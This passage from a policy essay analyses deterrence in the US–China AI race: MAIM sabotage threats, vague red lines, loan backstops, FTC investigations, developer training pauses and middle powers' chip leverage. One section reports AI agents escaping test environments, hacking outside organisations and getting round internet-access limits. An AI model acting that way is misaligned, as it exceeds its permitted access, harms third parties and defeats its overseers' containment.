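Delaney attaches probabilities to a similar chain of reasoning. He gives a chance of about 70 percent that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if those attacks happen, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are one researcher's judgements,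 and the 25 percent covers only cases in which China actually attacks, so it is not the chance that deterrence keeps the peace.

The first of his three probabilities may be the most open to dispute. James Fearon, who also wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a very advanced AI would not let a state reliably disarm a nuclear power. No one could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. If Fearon is right, a state that lost the AI race could still resist conquest and would have less reason to start a war over the race. But Mueller points out that leaders' beliefs about AI will matter more than its actual capabilities.

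### How Hendrycks and Khoja answer the critics

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, published their reply in September 2025. Wildeford and Delaney had doubted that one country would gain a dominant lead, since China seemed to be only months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They also answer the objection that governments may not see the danger in time, saying that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology and prepare cyberattacks.

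They also reject the charge, from Mazarr's RAND colleague Iskander Rehman and others, that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They think that describes the state trying to dominate everyone else. Attacking a data centre may seem outrageous now, but mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect attitudes to change in the same way.

Many critics compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, where attacks and culprits are clear and retaliation is reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison misses the point, because MAIM works by disabling a project rather than avenging an attack, so the victim doesn't need to know who was responsible. Sabotage can do damage without that knowledge. But they also say that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line, and such a warning depends more on the victim knowing who attacked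 it. Hendrycks and colleagues had noted that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives saboteurs cover. A developer that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault loses time but learns nothing about its rival's limits.

Another objection is that sabotage leaves a state no worse off than giving up would, since it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state has to spend money on protection, which slows it down, and it reveals its intentions if it refuses to negotiate. Forcing a state to spend this money is a real advantage of MAIM, but the inference about intentions is weaker, because a state that only fears attack would also protect its data centres.

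Hendrycks and Khoja think critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments under any policy, and MAIM at least adds communication and inspections. They see the threat of sabotage as a path to cooperation, because states are unlikely to accept inspections without a strong reason. But a government could adopt the communication and inspections without the threat, so the dispute is about whether its rivals would then agree to them.

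They say that a recursion can serve as a red line because most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The law also restrains people with vague words such as "reasonable".

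Both comparisons are loose. A power cut is sudden and everyone notices it, whereas AI research advances a little every week and mostly in private. Courts settle disagreements about what is reasonable, but a state accused of getting too close to superintelligence would have no judge to appeal to, and its accuser would also be its competitor.

### Caution below the line, or a hidden sprint

A vague red line can still make a state stop earlier than a clear one would. Mueller notes that an opponent can safely go almost up to an explicit line. Delaney's example is Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what a jet or drone must do before NATO shoots it down, but he thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

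An invented example shows when this works. Suppose AI advances in ten steps, and a state gains 10 from each safe step but loses 60 to sabotage if it crosses the line. If the state knows the line is at step eight, it stops at step seven. If the line is equally likely to be at any step from six to ten, its average position is still eight, but the state stops at step five. Taking the sixth step would give it an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 20 percent chance of losing 60, an average loss of 4.

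A state that gains 40 from each safe step, perhaps because it fears being overtaken, goes on to step eight, by which point it has a 60 percent chance of having crossed the line. The clear line would have stopped it at step seven. Vagueness therefore restrains a state that is fairly content with its position but encourages a desperate one to gamble. In the July 1914 crisis, too, Germany's fear of waiting mattered more than British vagueness.

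Vagueness can also reward speed and secrecy. If a rival has a 5 percent chance each month of deciding to sabotage a visible project, a careful project that takes a year has a 46 percent chance of being attacked, and a rushed one that takes four months has a 19 percent chance. If the rushed project can halve its monthly risk by hiding its work, its chance falls to about 10 percent. A threat meant to slow the race would then favour the fastest and most secretive project, which may also be the least safe.

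AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so feels pressure to attack first. Suppose a state would lose 1,000 units if a rival achieved dominance, and would lose 100 units by attacking, with an even chance of stopping the rival. The state gains on average by attacking whenever it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the rival is about to achieve dominance, so it could attack when the rival is probably not close. If the risk of war raised the expected loss from attacking to 500 units, an attack would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. Fear of war can therefore prevent mistaken attacks, but it also makes the threat of sabotage less believable.

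Sarah Kreps, the first contributor to the collection, thinks the main danger is the long, unclear period before full AGI, which she expects to be 15 to 30 years away. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She suggests that faster and more open development would shorten the period, and that AGI might later help governments predict how a crisis would unfold.

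Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is the problem, because companies already cut corners on safety to keep up with each other. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. If he is right, the unclear period will be much shorter than Kreps assumes, but governments will also have less time to learn how to interpret one another's projects.

Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed, because she assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests, computing use and similar signs. MAIM gives a leading state a reason to hide those signs, unless it believes that showing them will protect it from attack. The arrival of AGI would not end the uncertainty, since states might then worry about who would reach superintelligence first.

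The worst combination is probably a vague trigger and a rival that expects to lose badly by waiting. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had proposed something similar in *TIME* in 2023: an international ban on frontier AI development that its members would enforce, if necessary, by bombing a rogue data centre. Governments could monitor such a line more easily, but it would delay useful AI. A threat to attack over chips may also be harder to believe, because the danger would still be years away.

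A government could instead be clear about the trigger and vague about its response. Schelling thought that doubt about the response could strengthen a threat. For AI projects, this would mean agreeing in detail on what inspectors should look for, while leaving open what would happen to a state that refused inspection. This approach would reduce the reward for speed and secrecy, but only if the inspectors could recognise a dangerous project.

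### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine this promise with better intelligence, continued investment so that neither country falls far behind, and protection against attacks and accidents. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". Measures to protect the AI industry include spreading it across more sites and building spare capacity.

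Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than concentrate on winning the race or limiting its speed.

These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether a state should protect its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues see fortification as a sign that a state may be preparing to break out, while Mazarr sees it as a way to make an attack pointless. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller acknowledges both effects. A state can't protect its AI industry as fully as possible and also leave it exposed to reassure a rival.

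Which policy is safer depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, at different times in different fields, with no single moment that gives one country control over the rest. Rivals would then have little reason to attack preventively, and protecting data centres would calm both sides. If a recursion could instead produce an overwhelming lead within months, that protection might help the leader finish before anyone could stop it. Rivals would also find it hard to keep a promise not to interfere when breaking it might look like the only way to survive.

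### What governments have said and done

By late 2026 no government had publicly adopted a policy of threatening to sabotage any foreign AI project that came too close to superintelligence. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China has so far reasoned as MAIM describes. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Sabotage could have happened in secret, but secret attacks would not amount to a declared policy of deterrence.

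MIRI asked in April 2025 why states were not already making such threats. The closest American policy was the export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls slow a rival at much less risk than an attack. But they apply whether or not a particular project is dangerous, so they give Chinese developers no reason to choose safer methods.

The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met President Trump in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement used the broader name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China,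 US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

An incident channel could help a government find out whether a failure at a data centre was an accident or an attack, and the talks could eventually produce shared red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend both, but they fit Mazarr's approach equally well, because a government can agree to talk without threatening sabotage or promising to refrain from it.

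Doubt about sabotage therefore seems to come less from deliberate ambiguity than from governments not having decided what they would do, as with the United States and India in 1962. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that armed forces and intelligence agencies routinely prepare cyberattacks on rival technology. A government could then have a plan for attacking a rival's AI project before deciding what would justify using it.

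## Governments and third countries as outsiders to AI competition

Sabotage by a foreign rival is still mostly a future possibility, but AI companies already have to guess whether a government will stop them, leave them alone or rescue them. In the earlier example of two developers racing for a prize, a small chance that an outsider would stop risky projects was enough to make both careful, but the chance had to be larger if they also expected the outsider to cover their losses from accidents. Applying this to real companies is an inference, because little research has examined how much AI developers' caution depends on what they expect governments to do.

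### Hoping for a backstop

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the federal government could "backstop" the borrowing that pays for AI chips and data centres. Such a guarantee would lower the interest that lenders charge. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not asking for a backstop. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five major developers and if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then said that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

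Even a small chance of rescue can affect how much a company borrows. In an invented example, a building programme has a 40 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 60 percent chance of losing 80, so it loses 8 on average. If the company thinks there is a one in four chance that the government would cover the loss, the programme is worth 4 on average. It breaks even at a one in six chance, so a denial like Sacks's changes the decision only if it lowers the company's estimate below one in six.

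Sacks gave a good reason to believe him, since a government doesn't need to save a company it can replace. That reason is weaker if several developers fail together, as they might if they all borrowed against the same forecast of demand. Washington had also taken a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how some American companies present advanced AI as a matter of national security, which helps them attract resources and argue for lighter regulation. A government that accepts this argument has reason both to leave developers alone and to rescue them if they fail.

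Loan guarantees encourage a company to build too much, whereas cover for accidents gives it less reason to test its models. In an interview released the same week, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that the federal government is in effect the insurer of last resort for anything that gets big enough. He later explained that he meant catastrophes, such as a huge cyberattack using AI, and not bad investments. Financial risk and accident risk may still be connected, because a company with heavy debts is under more pressure to release its next model quickly.

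No leading developer has needed a rescue since then. Investors have kept funding them, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). So the government has not had to show whether it meant what Sacks said.

### Self-policing under investigation

American policy on the safety of AI models has been harder to predict. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials could examine the most advanced models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). In August the White House called in the big developers to end confusion about the rules. It kept the rules private, which made smaller companies unhappy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Private rules are a poor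 way to restrain a race, because a small developer that believes nobody is watching may cut corners even if officials intend to stop it.

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord is not a law and does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The Associated Press (2026) headlined its report *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Trump called the pact "morally binding" (The Daily Beast, *Trump, 80, Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Crusade With Embarrassing Mistake*).

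The Accord may still make it easier for the government to intervene later. Its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Outside auditors will also create records that a regulator could demand. For now, the auditors report to the company's own board, and no court can enforce the company's promises.

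A day after the signing, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating AI developers. The inquiry had begun that summer. In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic compulsory demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, and the FTC also planned to question senior executives under oath. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

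Ferguson also belongs to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October and which is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the group is meant more to keep American industry ahead than to regulate it. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

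A developer could take all this as a reason to expect either a lawsuit or no interference. The mixed message looks less like strategic ambiguity than like the Truman administration's half-hearted support for the Chinese Nationalists, which came from divided aims. The Daily Beast describes the White House as divided over how strictly to regulate AI, and there is no sign that anyone chose the mixed message to keep companies careful.

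The FTC's grounds for acting are also only loosely related to recklessness in a race. It can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, which it judges partly by comparing what a company told its customers with what it did. A company can reduce the risk of a suit by testing its models more, but also by promising less. Other official threats have had nothing to do with safety. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says the US government "threatened to destroy Anthropic" when the company refused to let officials use its systems for legal mass surveillance. A developer could conclude that displeasing the government is more dangerous than taking risks with a model.

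### What Brussels can stop

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models and order changes, and in serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. That is small compared with what a company might expect to gain from winning the race, so the power to keep a model off the European market probably deters companies more than the fines do.

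These rules mostly concern models that a company puts on the European market. A developer that used its best model only internally, to build the next one, might fall outside them, although many researchers worry most about this stage. A developer could also delay or skip a European release and keep racing at home.

American companies may also expect their own government to protect them. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American technology companies. Like a protégé, a company that relies on this threat has less reason to be careful. It is not known whether any developer has reasoned this way, or how firmly the Commission will use powers it has held for only a few months.

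### Why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, which is a rough test of whether the chance of intervention makes companies careful. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

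OpenAI paused again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools.

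Anthropic had its own incidents, in which models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also proposed a law to slow the industry. Anthropic had already voluntarily postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January.

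Anthropic's stated reason for the delay was to improve the model's security and its alignment, or how well it does what its makers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. But UA.News notes that smaller experiments continued and will make up some of the lost time.

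The timing of OpenAI's pauses matches its incidents better than it matches government policy. In September the president was arguing against any slowdown, so fear of a federal order is a weak explanation for a pause that began days before the Accord. Fear of lawsuits is harder to rule out. A company learns from an incident that its model is dangerous, but the incident also makes legal trouble more likely, so the timing can't distinguish concern about the danger from fear of lawsuits.

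Anthropic's November delay came about seven weeks after the FTC's demands and 11 days after its shares began trading. Expected intervention may have played a part, but the company had other reasons. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice had attracted them. He says those firms then become more interested in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced in ways outsiders cannot see. He also objects that by leading the race in order to improve standards, Anthropic encourages everyone to race.

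A company that asks for regulation may expect to benefit from it. If two developers would both gain from being careful, but neither can be careful alone without losing ground to the other, both would benefit from an outsider restraining them. They therefore have reason to ask for restraint, whereas states that want their neighbour's territory rarely ask to be deterred. A developer's request is more believable if it slows down first. A more cynical explanation is that companies ask for strict rules because these burden small competitors most. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking this advantage.

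Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If Anthropic had expected the longer wait to become law soon, it would have lost less by adopting it early. Its choice weakly suggests that competition influenced it more than the prospect of a law did.

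A better test would compare companies that faced the same legal threat but had different safety records. The FTC's demands do not allow that comparison, because the agency sent them to the two companies whose agents were already known to have hacked others. The documents the FTC collects might help if they show what executives said before each pause. Based on the public evidence, OpenAI paused mainly because its models had escaped its control, while Anthropic's motives in November are too mixed to separate.

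Pressure for a law is growing. In an Associated Press–NORC poll cited by CBS News, 64 percent of American adults said AI is developing too fast. Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A developer that expects such a law could slow down early or hurry to finish before the law arrives.

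The government can also discourage restraint. Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. He probably meant competition law, under which rivals who agree to produce less can face prosecution. If so, two developers who both want to slow down have to worry that the authorities will punish them for agreeing to do it.

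### What suppliers could withhold

In the AI competition between the United States and China, the possible outsiders are other countries, which writers on AI usually call middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the term has no settled definition. Companies in a few of these countries make products that neither superpower can easily replace. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung produce most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

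Cutting off these supplies would slow a superpower but not stop it, because its existing chips would keep working. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and is adding another 100 evenly over the coming year, and its project needs 150 unit-years of computing. The project would take one year with the new chips and a year and a half without them. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, so a half-year delay could decide who comes first. A cutoff would delay a project much less if it began only weeks before completion.

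The suppliers have already used most of their leverage against China. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines there, and American export controls stop TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese customers. Threatening to withhold these products would not deter China, because it already cannot buy them. The suppliers could still offer sales as a reward, but Washington would object, and it could enforce its objection because ASML's machines contain American technology.

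Each supplier is also exposed to retaliation. Taiwan needs American weapons and perhaps American troops. South Korea hosts some 28,500 American soldiers, and Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to import equipment for their large factories in China.

Such a dispute can spread quickly, as one did in 2025. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Carmakers in several countries ran short of parts, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control. Those chips had little to do with AI, but a government considering a much larger step would remember the episode.

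### Can middle powers deter a superpower?

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Alex Amadori and colleagues, argues that middle powers are too weak to compete in a race between AI superpowers or to stop it by unilateral pressure. The paper assumes fast AI progress and no international agreement to prevent dangerous AI. In this scenario, the superpowers race for systems that would give them an overwhelming advantage. The race ends with one superpower dominating the world, the one falling behind attacking first, or the superpowers losing control of the AI. Middle powers' safety depends on one superpower winning without a war, keeping control of its AI and then choosing to respect their independence.

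This conclusion follows fairly directly from the assumptions. A superpower that believes victory would give it lasting dominance will accept almost any economic loss to win. If AI instead brings gradual advantages, a chip embargo might cost more than the lead is worth. The conclusion is also limited to unilateral action. In a companion paper, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, Amadori and colleagues see more hope in a coalition that starts without the superpowers and jointly pressures them.

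Forethought also thinks that middle powers will be left far behind by default, but it recommends siding with the United States. It argues that they should provide the chips, machines and diplomatic support the United States needs to beat China, in return for guaranteed access to the best AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. To make sure the United States keeps its side of the deal, Forethought says, they should build up relations with China and be willing to send their chips there if the Americans deny them access.

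The middle powers that Forethought describes behave more like a protégé that might change sides than like an outside power. In Zagare and Kilgour's game, a protégé gets the most reliable support when its protector doubts its loyalty, which gives Forethought's advice some theoretical support. A threat to change sides is hard to believe from Taiwan, which would be turning to China, the country that claims it. The threat is more believable from the Netherlands. Forethought concedes that the idea is far outside what governments now discuss.

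The bargain is also meant to secure a share of the benefits and would do little to slow the race. If it worked, the United States would race with more chips and more allies. Forethought lists pressure for a pause among the possible uses of middle-power influence but expects the United States might refuse. Its more drastic proposals come closer to deterrence. Allies could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke the agreement, which resembles the sabotage threats of MAIM. They could also insist that any superintelligence be built to refuse to overpower them. Forethought admits that this would be hard to verify, and that the United States would have to give an AI permanent power to make the promise truly binding.

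### The room for neutrality

A country that joined neither camp could trade with both and avoid becoming a target of either. It would also keep the ability to favor either camp, which Crawford's pivotal deterrence requires. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that whether this is possible depends on how the superpowers come to see AI.

If the United States and China treat AI mainly as something to sell, like oil, a middle power needs only a good source of income and can bargain with both, much as India has done. This could be the most stable arrangement, according to AI Frontiers. If they treat AI as a weapon, they will share it only with trusted partners, and every other country will have to choose a patron or make do with older systems. The choice is hardest if the United States restricts access to its models while China offers its own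 cheaply. A country might then accept the Chinese offer and later discover that it needed American models for its defence.

Governments had less room to stay neutral by late 2026 than a year earlier. Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model, which Forethought takes as a sign that access to the best AI is under threat. In December 2025 the United States launched the Pax Silica Declaration, which commits governments to secure supply chains for AI. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign, and India, the usual example of a country that balances between rival powers, joined in February 2026. The declaration does not oblige anyone to stop trading with China, but a supplier that has signed it will find it harder to persuade Beijing that it might favour either side.

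### Who could play Britain's part?

Britain before 1914 could expect to affect the outcome of a war, wanted to restrain both France and Germany, and had at least some chance of being believed by each. The judgements in the table are inferences from the evidence above.

| Outsider | Able to tip the outcome? | Wants to restrain both rivals? | Believed by both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, over American developers | Yes | Only partly, since it wants them to beat China | Doubtful while the president promises not to slow them |
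| European Commission, over the same developers | Partly, through its market | Yes | Probably for fines, less so for a ban |
| Taiwan, between the superpowers | Yes, if it acts early | Perhaps, but it cannot risk American protection | No |
| Netherlands | Yes, over several years | Perhaps | Not by Washington, which can retaliate |
| South Korea | Partly | Perhaps | No, as both can hurt its companies |

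None of them has all three. The American government comes closest with companies, because it could stop any of them tomorrow, but it has no settled wish to do so. It is also competing with China in the larger race, and the two governments have only begun to talk about AI. A law with clear triggers for intervention would change what developers believe far more than another voluntary accord would.

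Among countries, the Netherlands is the closest match to Britain, since it has no foreign troops on its soil to lose and both superpowers want ASML's machines. But Britain could use its own navy without anyone's permission, whereas the Dutch would be threatening to withhold machines that depend on American parts.

The suppliers would be stronger together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China run a joint council to halt progress towards superintelligence, and describes them as likely to admit other states with "specific leverage over AI development". Suppliers would then have a say only after the superpowers had agreed to restrain themselves. To have influence earlier, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have to offer chips and chipmaking machines to both powers on the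 same condition, perhaps that inspectors could see how each used them, and cut off whichever refused. China might welcome the offer, since it cannot buy the best equipment now. The United States would lose an advantage and would probably try to break up the coalition, starting with the members it defends.
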